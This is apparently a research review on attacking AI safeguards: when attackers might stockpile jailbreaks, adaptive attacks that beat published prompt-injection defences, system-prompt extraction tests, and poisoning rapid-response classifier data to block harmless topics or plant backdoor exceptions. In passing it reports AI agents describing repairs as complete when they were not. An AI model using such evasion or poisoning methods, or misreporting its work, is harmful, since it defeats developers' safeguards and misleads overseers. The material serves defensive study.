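Much better data exist for software. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND obtained records of 207 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. They used 127 of these to estimate how long a flaw stays secret. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so they used survival analysis, which counts such a flaw as having lasted at least until then. The average was 6.9 years and the median about 5.1. A quarter of the flaws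 became public within 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

The blog post's formula assumes a constant monthly risk of discovery. That assumption fitted the RAND data reasonably well, but with an average of 6.9 years it would take two years for a quarter of the flaws to become public, so the risk may be somewhat higher at the start.

Other figures are lower. The group had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and the seven that became public had lasted 1.4 years on average, but this sample is very small and leaves out any that survived. A later RAND report gives average life spans of about three years for the two longest-lived categories of software. It uses a catalogue of publicly known flaws, which omits those still secret, so the two studies may not be measuring the same thing.

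If a jailbreak had a half-life of five years, an attacker following the formula would save it for seven years. Jailbreaks probably don't last nearly that long. A software flaw can stay useful even after the vendor fixes it, because many owners are slow to install the fix. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30% of disclosed flaws remained unpatched after a month. An AI company, however, can block a jailbreak for every user at once by changing a classifier on its own servers.

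It is also less clear than it seems how much using a flaw shortens its life. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days for zero-day attacks, far less than the 6.9 years in the RAND data, but the two figures come from different sets of flaws. None of the researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a customer's use had exposed one of their exploits. They thought most exploits stopped working because programmers happened to rewrite the code. But the researchers rarely knew how customers used the exploits, so they might not have noticed if use had exposed one.

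### What would change the best wait

The blog post's formula has no equivalent of stealth, because it covers only a single use. Suppose that a jailbreak has a half-life of 6 months, and that it has a chance S of escaping a fix if it is used today. Using it today and again in five months is worth 1 + 1.34S, while saving it for a single use in five months is worth 1.34. The attacker should use it today if S is above about 25%. A few careful requests might well have a better chance than that, but a large campaign probably would not.

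How value grows matters just as much. The post assumes that value rises by the same amount with each doubling of capability, but acknowledges that the true rise could be faster or slower. If value also doubled each time, the attacker would never have a reason to stop waiting as long as the half-life exceeded 3.6 months. If today's models already did everything the attacker wanted, waiting would gain nothing, as with the stolen credit cards. An attacker whose plan needs a more capable model than any available today loses nothing by holding a jailbreak.

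Errors in METR's measurements would make little difference. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% change would put the best wait for a 6-month half-life between 4.7 and 5.4 months. METR's use of benchmark tasks is a more serious problem. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI can complete in real work inside OpenAI are much shorter than METR's trend implies, and have been lengthening more slowly. If the value of misuse grew half as fast, the best wait would fall to about a month and a half.

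Jailbreaks seem to do less damage to a model's performance as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to several Claude models and tested them on multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. This gives an attacker an extra reason to wait for a better model before using a bypass. But a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% in a preliminary test on an agentic task, so the advantage may not extend to complicated operations.

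A saved jailbreak also has to work on the later model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models that had all received the same kind of safety training. In 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, the same one of 91 jailbreak templates worked best on both models. This fell to 27% when the two models were pretrained separately on the same data from different random starting points. Yet the prompts that worked best on one model were only about 7% less effective on the other. A strong jailbreak may therefore keep most of its effectiveness on a new model even if it is no longer the best one available. These models were far smaller than commercial ones and had no safety classifiers, which a developer can replace along with the model.

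New models also arrive at intervals, so the risk that a jailbreak stops working is probably less steady than a half-life implies. Suppose a new model comes out every 3.6 months, a jailbreak is worth one unit now and one more after each release it survives, and it can fail only at a release. Holding the jailbreak through the first release doubles its value, which is worthwhile if its chance of surviving is better than even. Holding it through the second raises its value only from 2 to 3, so the chance has to be above two-thirds. A half-life of 6 months corresponds to a 66% chance per release, just below two-thirds, so the attacker should wait for one new model and then use the jailbreak.

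Rivals give the attacker a reason to hurry. If another attacker has the same jailbreak and would, on average, use it and get it fixed within six months, the jailbreak's average lifetime falls from 8.7 months to 3.5. That is slightly less than the doubling time, so the first attacker should act immediately, and the rival can make the same calculation. Axelrod and Iliev similarly predict that when more people search for flaws, owners will use them sooner and pay less for them.

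Different people seem to rarely find the same software flaw independently. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.8% of a stockpile of flaws in a typical year. This figure is a median across years and includes flaws that the survival analysis left out, so it is lower than the lifetimes would suggest. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the study counts only flaws that became public, whereas an owner may care more about rivals who find the same flaw and keep quiet. Jailbreak hunters concentrate on a handful of models, so they probably find the same methods more often.

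Finally, an attacker who can easily find another jailbreak has little reason to save this one. Davies (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers had broken every system they tried, although the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models. A well-funded group can still easily afford seven hours of expert work, but saving jailbreaks will make more sense if the time needed keeps rising.

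### Judging safeguards by the attacks seen so far

If some attackers wait, a developer who judges a safeguard by the attacks it has faced will overestimate its strength. Axelrod and Iliev give the same warning about computer networks, where a quiet period may only mean that the stakes are not yet high enough. The blog post adds that many capable attackers may not have started looking for jailbreaks, because today's models are too weak to be useful to them.

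The attacks a developer sees would also be a biased sample. In the blog post's model, attackers immediately use jailbreaks that they expect to last less than about two and a half months and hold back the more durable ones, so the developer's records would make jailbreaks look easier to fix than they are. Hired testers have less reason to hold back, so their results are probably a better guide. Davies' finding that every system could be broken already shows that safeguards can be weak even when the public sees few successful attacks.

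None of this is evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks. The blog post calls it "reasonably likely" that some very well-funded groups are, but it relies on an analogy with software exploits and names no group. A lack of powerful attacks is consistent with stockpiling, but equally consistent with there being no powerful jailbreaks to save, or nobody willing to use them. One jailbreaker publicly withheld a method in July 2026, but that was a single method rather than a stockpile. Stronger evidence would be a set of jailbreaks that first appeared in attacks on a new model, with dated records showing that their owner had them working on an older one and chose to wait.

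## Experiments with attackers who know the defence

Researchers often test a safeguard by running a fixed list of old attacks against it and counting how many get through. This overstates the safeguard's strength, because nobody designed those attacks to beat it and its developers may have used similar ones to build it. Real attackers can also try again after a failure.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One defence, the self-reminder, adds a note about safety after the user's message. Another, spotlighting, marks off the user's text and tells the model to treat it as data. A layered defence combines the two and has the model review its own answer before releasing it. In the fixed test, each defence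 faced one prewritten prompt for each of 300 harmful behaviours. In the adaptive test, another language model had up to ten attempts at each behaviour and could read every reply before trying again.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed list | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed list | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
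| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Testing against a fixed list of attacks can mislead even a developer who only wants to know which of two defences is better. On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting had about the same attack success rate in the fixed test, but the attacker with ten attempts succeeded almost twice as often against spotlighting as against the self-reminder.

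Much of the attacker's gain came from trying repeatedly. On a sample of 100 behaviours, the researchers hid Qwen's replies from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed. The attacker still beat the layered defence on 41 behaviours, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the fixed test. The attacker was a small model, and a more capable one may learn more from the replies. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that an attacker who refined one attack step by step succeeded more often than one who spent the same number of queries on separate attempts.

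### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best-known adaptive tests are in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. All their methods follow the same loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores how close each one came to the attacker's goal, and uses the most promising to write the next batch.

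One automated attacker used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make its successful attempts more likely. It had 32 sessions of five attempts at each target, and it had access to the methods section of the paper that described the defence. A second used an evolutionary search, in which a language model kept rewriting the best attacks so far, for up to 800 queries. The researchers used a third method, which calculates which changes to the text would help most, against only one defence. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions, but did not know which defence, if any, they faced.

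The researchers tested most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
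| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard are filters. PIGuard resisted the search best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. The fixed attack poorly predicted how well both the defences and the model would resist the search. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases.

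The other five defences did no better. The reported success rate for attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, was 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. Attackers using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two other defences based on training. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimized safety instruction to the prompt. Data Sentinel checks whether an input stops a detector model from repeating a secret key. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the attacker got past it and made the main model perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

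In tests on MELON, knowing the defence clearly helped the attacker, but the search usually succeeded without that knowledge. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats any action that occurs in both runs as a sign of injection. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked. When given the paper and the code, it found injections that took effect only in the real run and succeeded 95% of the time. The search didn't seem to need new ideas, since the researchers noticed no strategy that wasn't already in the literature or on the internet.

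Contestants and the search attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. On each one, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the contestants, because many of them tried each combination and the search ran only once. Three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

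Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, and deliberately did not study how hard it would be. A company that monitors its users might block an account long before its 800th attack. The researchers also left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted material. Hidden instructions can't change such a plan, so most of the attacks would have failed by design. But these agents can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what they read, such as following the directions in an email.

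### An output filter that did not leak

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine set-ups, including one with no defence, against more than 20,000 attacks. The target was a chatbot whose system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) contained three secrets, such as a database access code. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the five that had revealed the most, and rewrote them for the next round. Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both attacker and chatbot, with its built-in safety filters turned off.

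Most of the defences looked strong at first, and none had leaked everything after 25 rounds. An input filter failed in round 39, a list of security rules in round 49, and tags around the user's text in round 84. A scheme that ranked the developer's instructions above the user's lasted until round 247. The defence that placed security rules at both ends of the prompt had leaked only a fragment of its instructions by round 25, but it leaked nearly all of them in round 277. In each case the attacker made little progress for a long time and then broke through in a single round, so a short test would have missed the failure.

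Only the two set-ups with an output filter held for all 500 rounds. The filter is ordinary program code outside the model that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, and an attacker's messages can't change that rule. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would total 30,000.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the filter and the scoring program searched replies for much the same text. If the model had encoded a secret, the reply could have passed the filter and still been counted as no leak. The attacker also used the scores to decide which messages to develop, so it had no reason to pursue encoded replies. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs would miss encoded or paraphrased secrets.

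Their data also suggest that the other defences, when all combined, worked without output filtering. In that test, 23 of 5,000 attacks revealed something, but the worst leak scored 0.10. A single secret was worth 0.30, so the combination did not reveal a complete secret either.

The test did not cover attacks spread over several messages or instructions hidden in documents. The researchers tested other companies' models only without a defence. GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

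An exact filter also needs a list of what to block. A developer can list three passwords, but not every possible set of instructions for making a weapon. Filters against harmful answers therefore have to judge meaning, and Xin and colleagues' adaptive attacker usually got past such a filter.

### Attacking a repair

The defender did not change the defence in response to the attacker in any of these experiments. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) came closer, using ordinary software. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took turns attacking and repairing five programs over many rounds. The programs' flaws had no public description or fix. The defender could see the attacker's exploits, and the attacker could read the defender's repairs.

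In 117 rounds, the defender moved first and changed the program's source code. The attacker won 115 of them. In one round, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original exploit. The attacker then read the repair and found a way around it, as a later test showed. This attacker was reactive and had an unusually good view of the fix. Users of open-source software can read every repair, but an AI company that retrains a classifier doesn't have to publish the new version.

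Failed repairs may explain many of the attackers' 115 wins. An attacker could win by getting around a working repair, but also won if the repair broke the program or kept it from building, and the researchers examined only five rounds in detail. In a separate test, agents tried to repair the same five programs without anyone attacking the result, and their average scores on three of them were between 0 and 0.08 out of 1. Those three programs account for 47 of the 117 rounds.

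Heldt and colleagues also warn that the rounds are not independent trials. The same agents continued from round to round, and each round started from the code the previous one had left. A defender might lose ten rounds in a row because it misunderstood one flaw at the start. The 117 rounds therefore contain much less information than 117 repairs by fresh agents would, and the attacker's 98% win rate is not an estimate of how often a new repair would fail.

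Another of their measurements is more informative about narrow fixes because it separates stopping one exploit from removing the weakness. In 524 periods, the original exploit no longer worked and the researchers had tried at least one other. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of these, or 18%, though these periods are also not independent and some cover unfinished repairs. The agents often could not tell whether they had finished. In a sample of repairs to these programs, nine of the twelve that agents described as complete earned less than full marks.

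### Defences that held up better

Some newer defences have done well against attackers who knew how they worked. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, broke a defence called JBShield and then built another to avoid its weakness. JBShield looks inside a model for signs of harmful content and signs of a jailbreak, and raises an alarm only if it finds both, so an attacker who knows this rule has to hide only one. Derya and Sunar's attack did this and succeeded 53.4% of the time in its strongest main test on Llama-3-8B, where JBShield's developers had reported 0%.

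Their replacement measures the model's internal tendency to refuse at three depths of the network and five positions in the text, then compares the pattern with those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts. A jailbreak has to weaken this tendency, but doing so makes the pattern look abnormal. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many steps.

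That attacker added optimized strings of characters to a request. The new defence detected only 58% of jailbreaks from PAIR, a method that writes fluent, natural prompts, so a real attacker might do better by switching methods. Derya and Sunar tested only one model.

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained models so that their internal activity just before answering a disguised request matches their activity for the same request stated plainly, which they would normally refuse. They then trained a new attacker against each defended model. Attackers trained against the five undefended models jailbroke them nearly every time, but success fell to almost zero on three of the models after the defence training.

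The method worked less well against prompt injection. It failed on one model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, and attackers succeeded 37.0% of the time on another, GPT-OSS-20B. On GPT-OSS-20B, a fixed test would again have made the wrong defence look better. On one standard set of attacks, 4.4% succeeded against a rival method that trains the model on its written answers, compared with 29.6% against this method. But the rival method did worse against an adaptive attacker, who succeeded 57.4% of the time.

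Both teams attacked their own defences, which is a better test than a fixed list of attacks but may still miss the best attack. Data Sentinel's developers had also tried some adaptive attacks on it before Nasr and colleagues broke it.

### Training attackers and defenders together

A developer can also train a model against an adaptive attacker. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker called GPT-Red at the same time as a group of defenders. The attacker earned a reward when a prompt injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task, so they could not succeed by refusing everything. In a smaller experiment, the attacker would find a strategy, the defender would learn to resist it, and the attacker would move on to another. The researchers used many defenders because an attacker trained against only one often settled on a narrow family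 of attacks.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked the new model in scenarios outside its training, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded, even without the monitoring that OpenAI adds to its products. But *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which describes training an attacker and a defender in a similar way, points out that a defender should be expected to resist the attacker it trained with. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition, but that is a fixed list of old attacks. On the strongest attacks and the types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, and Wallace and colleagues themselves call robustness "far from solved".

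In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained four attackers and four safety classifiers together and added an explicit penalty for false positives. The best classifier reduced jailbreak success against a small open model from 36.0% to 4.6%, while WildGuard, an existing classifier trained on fixed data, reduced it to 8.9%. With the new classifier, the system refused 3.8% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 2.1% without a classifier and 4.2% with WildGuard. That 1.7-point increase over no classifier is much smaller than the increase from Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defence, which raised refusals on the same kind of prompt from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

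Pahwa and colleagues used the same method to train models that review code for security flaws. Here the attackers also wrote harmless changes and were rewarded more when a reviewer wrongly flagged them, so the reviewers practised against attempts to provoke overcorrection, which most of these experiments leave out. Reviewers trained against an attacker that kept learning scored 64.8% on unfamiliar programs, compared with 60.8% for those trained against a fixed attacker and 50% for guessing. However, the attackers could only vary how they hid a few known kinds of flaw, and the jailbreak classifier inherits any blind spots of the model that judged the attacks in training.

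Other researchers discourage blanket refusal by mixing harmless requests into training and rewarding the defender for answering them. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) do this, and *MAGIC* (2026) uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

### Attacking a fix that does not exist yet

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that attackers who can probe a defence will beat most defences that look good against a fixed list of attacks. They provide much less evidence about whether anyone can predict a fix. *MAGIC* describes its attacker as anticipating the defender's reaction, but the researchers freeze the defender while they train the attacker, so "reaction" here means the current defender's answer to a prompt, not how the defender will change later. GPT-Red was also rewarded for beating the current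 defender. Its training did not encourage feints, because an attack that failed against that defender but weakened the next version would have earned no reward.

The agents in Heldt and colleagues' experiment could in principle have planned ahead, since they kept their sessions from one round to the next. But the attacker could win a round only by defeating the current repair, so the results don't show whether it planned ahead or just reacted quickly.

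To test whether attackers anticipate a fix, researchers would have to let them act before it and score only what they achieve after it. They could tell some of the attackers how the developer builds its fixes and leave the others to guess. If the informed attackers chose different attacks before the fix and did better after it, they probably did better because they predicted it.

Adaptive attacks could still help someone who anticipates a fix, if they can build a copy of it and start attacking that at once. GPT-Red did something similar with an existing system. Given a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, it practised on a simulation and then got the real agent to cut an item's price to 50 cents. An attacker who expects a company to use rapid response could similarly retrain an open classifier on variants of their own jailbreak, then search for other variants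 that get past it.

Whether attacks that beat an attacker's copy of a fix would also beat the real one depends on how good the copy is. In Bayoumi and colleagues' tests, only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen model worked when the researchers tried them once on Llama behind the same defence. Chang and colleagues found that jailbreaks carried over much better between models with the same safety training. Attacks developed against a predicted fix would probably carry over at a rate somewhere in between, since the attacker might know the company's method but not its data.

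## Experiments on poisoning the data used for fixes

An attacker who cannot see a developer's training data may still be able to poison it, because rapid response trains the new classifier on jailbreaks that attackers wrote.

### How rapid response works

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggested that developers should rely less on finding a defence that withstands every jailbreak and more on blocking new ones quickly. The method starts when the developer catches a jailbreak that got past the current classifier, typically by checking the model's answers afterwards. Another model then writes many variants of the jailbreak, a step called proliferation. In the paper's experiments, this model summarized the strategy behind the jailbreak and applied it to other harmful requests. The developer then retrains the classifier on the variants and ordinary harmless requests, so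 that it learns to tell them apart.

The researchers tried this with six jailbreak strategies and three models, including GPT-4o. They trained the classifier on one example of each strategy and about 1,000 variants of that example. The success rate of attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered strategies that were not in the training data, such as requests in Morse code instead of another cipher, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15.

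When the researchers retrained the classifier on the single examples alone, 12% of all attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of generated variants. They also tested a simpler fix, in which a model wrote text patterns for the system to block. This worked well against the original strategies but lost much more of its effect against the altered ones, as expected of a narrow fix.

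The researchers chose the altered strategies in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who learned how the method works might design jailbreaks to exploit it. They also thought rapid response alone might not be enough where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since adopted the method in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, and describes OpenAI's process for hardening its Atlas browser as a similar method for agents.

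### Classifiers that label their own training data

A developer can also retrain a classifier on a schedule, without waiting for a new jailbreak to cause trouble. *JailbreaksOverTime* trained a detector on one month of human-labelled requests from early 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. Without retraining, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then had the detector label each week's requests and retrained it on its own labels. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless requests, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining on human labels. But about three-quarters of the jailbreaks came from only 76 texts, which the researchers had combined with different harmful requests. The detector therefore repeatedly received texts it had already processed.

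Self-labelling needed enough initial human-labelled data and frequent retraining to work well. With only one week of human-labelled data and monthly retraining, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%. It would have caught 95.5% without retraining and 99.8% with human labels. It caught only 10% and 14% of the successful jailbreaks from two automated methods that were not in its training data. A separate monitor, which extracted the jailbreak from a suspicious prompt and tried it on ten other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%.

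The study assumes that attackers do not design jailbreaks around the detector. An attacker who did might gain more than one successful jailbreak, because whatever the detector misses goes into the next training set as a harmless example. Such an attacker might start with jailbreaks that only just pass and gradually teach the detector to overlook a whole family of them. Rapid response seems less vulnerable to this, since attackers can add only examples labeled harmful to its training data.

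### Earlier attacks on worm and spam filters

That restriction did not protect older defences. In the early 2000s, researchers built systems to stop worms, programs that copy themselves between computers. These systems collected suspicious network traffic and automatically produced signatures, or rules for recognizing and blocking a worm.

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker could turn an automatic signature generator against the network it protected. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, explain how the attack worked on a system called Autograph. The attacker first behaved suspiciously enough for Autograph to start learning from its traffic, then sent traffic that resembled ordinary use. Autograph produced rules against that traffic and so blocked legitimate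 users.

Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, studied the opposite failure, in which the signature misses the worm. Their main example was Polygraph, a system that could look for features shared by every sample of a worm. An attacker can add decoy features that the worm does not need and include each one in most copies but not all. The signature then requires any decoys that the samples so far happen to share, and it misses every new copy that lacks one of them. If there are α decoys, each copy includes each decoy with probability p, and the system has s samples, the expected share of new copies that the signature misses is

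1 − p^(α × p^s)

With 400 decoys, each included in a copy of the worm with probability 0.99, a signature built from 10 samples misses 97% of new copies. The figure falls to 77% with 100 samples and 3% with 500, but the worm keeps spreading while the system collects them. Newsome and colleagues calculated that this kind of attack could let a worm infect 33% of vulnerable computers, when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%. Every sample was a real copy of the worm with a correct label, so more careful labelling would not have helped. The attacker was also anticipating the defence, because decoys are useful only if somebody builds a signature from the samples.

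Spam filters have a similar weakness. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam. In one test, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%.

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. For example, a word that has appeared in 10 of 5,000 spam messages and 100 of 5,000 legitimate ones gets a basic score of 0.09, where 0 means typical of legitimate mail and 1 means typical of spam. If an attacker sends 100 more spam messages containing the word and the filter trains on them, the score rises to 0.52.

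The researchers filled their attack messages with 90,000 common words. When these messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the data because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the training mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined.

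One defence trained the filter with and without each message and discarded any message that clearly made it worse. In a small test, this caught every message from the broad attack without wrongly discarding any others. It could not recognize messages aimed at one particular email that the victim had not yet received, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, because they did little to worsen the filter's performance on the test mail.

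### Eighteen corrupted jailbreaks

Huang and colleagues, of Princeton, Anthropic and other institutions, tested whether rapid response could fail in the same way. Their attacker can only submit jailbreaks, and expects the developer to train on them. The attacker cannot change the harmless examples or any labels. Each submission must also remain a harmful request, because otherwise the developer would have no reason to collect it. A separate model judged 97% of the corrupted submissions harmful, compared with 90% of ordinary jailbreaks. The attack works by corrupting the synthetic examples that the developer generates from the submissions.

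The researchers retrained Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, and used several versions of Google's Gemini to write the variants. The training set had 6,000 examples. Half were harmless requests from real users, and the other half were variants of 900 jailbreaks, with 300 from each of three known methods. Each jailbreak therefore produced an average of 3.33 training examples. If the attacker wants to corrupt a share p of N training examples, and each submission produces α of them, the number of submissions needed is

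r = p × N / α

Each submission produces about 3.33 training examples, so the attacker needs 18 submissions to corrupt 1% of the 6,000-example training set, or about 60 examples. The true share was somewhat below 1% because the corruption did not always work.

The figure of 1% understates the attacker's role. Eighteen jailbreaks were 2% of all those submitted and 6% of those from the method the attacker used. Each submission could have much more influence when the developer has only a few examples, as will often be the case when responding quickly to a new kind of jailbreak. In the main test by Peng and colleagues, the developer had only one example of each strategy and generated about 1,000 variants from it, so whoever supplied that example could have affected all of them.

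### Making a fix block harmless users

An attacker might want the new classifier to block harmless requests of a chosen kind. Huang and colleagues tried this with particular formats, subjects and company products. With the 1% attack, the classifier blocked these shares of harmless requests:

| Target of the attack | Harmless requests of that kind blocked |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% |
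| Text in JSON, a common data format | 100% |
| Plain-text questions | 91% |
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High-school biology | 47% |
| Questions that mention ChatGPT | 95% to 98% |

A classifier retrained on clean data blocked almost none of the questions in the format and subject tests. The format attacks also worked on questions the attacker had not used, so the poisoned classifier had learned to block the format itself, not just familiar questions.

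Most of the attacks were fairly precise. When the attacker targeted a subject, the classifier blocked 4.7% of questions on other subjects on average, although the attack on econometrics spread further into related fields. The attack on ChatGPT affected fewer than 12% of questions about Claude and Gemini in one test and 19% of questions about Claude in another.

The attacker could not fully control this precision because it also depended on how the developer trained the classifier. When the researchers updated the classifier after smaller batches of examples, an attack targeting Gemini caused it to block 98% of questions about Gemini, but also 56% of those about ChatGPT and 47% of those about Claude.

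A narrowly targeted attack would be hard to notice in overall statistics. Suppose a classifier normally blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, the rate Anthropic reported for its two-step system. If a poisoned update also blocked every request on a subject that accounts for one request in 1,000, the overall rate would triple to 0.15%, and the developer would probably investigate. If the subject accounted for one request in 100,000, the rate would rise only to 0.051%, even though the model would be useless to anyone asking about that subject.

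The results for ordinary requests in general are less clear. Huang and colleagues report a maximum false-positive rate of 88% with 1% of the data corrupted, but a range of 39% to 50% with 5% corrupted. Even a 39% rate would make a classifier unusable.

A broad attack could therefore force the developer to raise the blocking threshold, so an attacker who provokes overcorrection could end up facing a weaker filter. Nelson and colleagues saw a similar effect when they adjusted SpamBayes's thresholds to compensate for poisoning. The filter no longer classified legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all real spam as "unsure".

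The developer could instead go back to the old classifier and start again, which would leave the original jailbreak working for longer. A developer in a hurry might also release the poisoned classifier, particularly if, like Anthropic with Fable 5, it expects some extra false positives anyway.

### Planting an exception

Other attackers might want the classifier to let certain harmful requests through. They could plant a backdoor, a hidden exception that applies only when a request contains something the attacker has chosen. This should be difficult under the experiment's rules, because everything the attacker submits enters the training set labelled as harmful.

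Huang and colleagues nevertheless corrupted the synthetic examples so that the classifier treated a chosen concept as a sign of safety. When the concept came from popular fiction, the poisoned classifier missed 87% of harmful requests that included it, compared with 6% for a classifier trained on clean data. When the concept was a common type of harmless request, the poisoned classifier missed 96%, and 98% when the researchers expressed that concept in words that had not appeared in training. The exception therefore covered more than one exact phrase.

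The exception also applied to jailbreaks that the classifier had just learned to block. With the fictional concept, the classifier missed 55% of jailbreaks from the PAIR method, compared with none after clean training. The results varied considerably between methods. A third concept, a writing style, had no effect on jailbreaks written in cipher when the researchers expressed it briefly, but a longer version let 41% of them through.

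The researchers also found that adding the chosen concept to a harmful request made the activity in the classifier's later layers look more like its activity for harmless requests. Adding random text of the same length did not have this effect, so the extra length alone can't explain the result.

All these measurements followed a single round of retraining. An exception might survive later rounds, but the experiment does not show how long it would last. An attacker would also have to test whether the exception worked, and each test would give the developer another chance to discover it.

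### Defences against poisoned submissions

The researchers first tried having a small Gemini model screen each submitted jailbreak before the developer generated variants from it. The model missed 10.3% of the corrupted submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It did worst on the attack against programming requests, where it missed 24.1%.

If the screen misses 10.3% of corrupted jailbreaks, an attacker has to submit about 175 to get 18 past it, and the developer receives 157 warnings. For the attack on programming requests, 75 submissions would be enough. Screening therefore forces the attacker to submit more jailbreaks and makes the attack much easier to notice.

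The screen was less effective at cleaning the submissions. When the researchers tried to remove the corrupted part from submissions that it had correctly flagged, 35% ended up empty and 56% still contained traces of the corruption. Discarding flagged submissions would be simpler, and the developer would lose only 3.8% of its genuine examples. But an attacker who knew the developer did this might make a jailbreak look corrupted to keep it out of the training data.

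A more effective change was to have Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, write the variants instead. In the attack on professional law, the share of harmless questions blocked fell from 98% to 0%.

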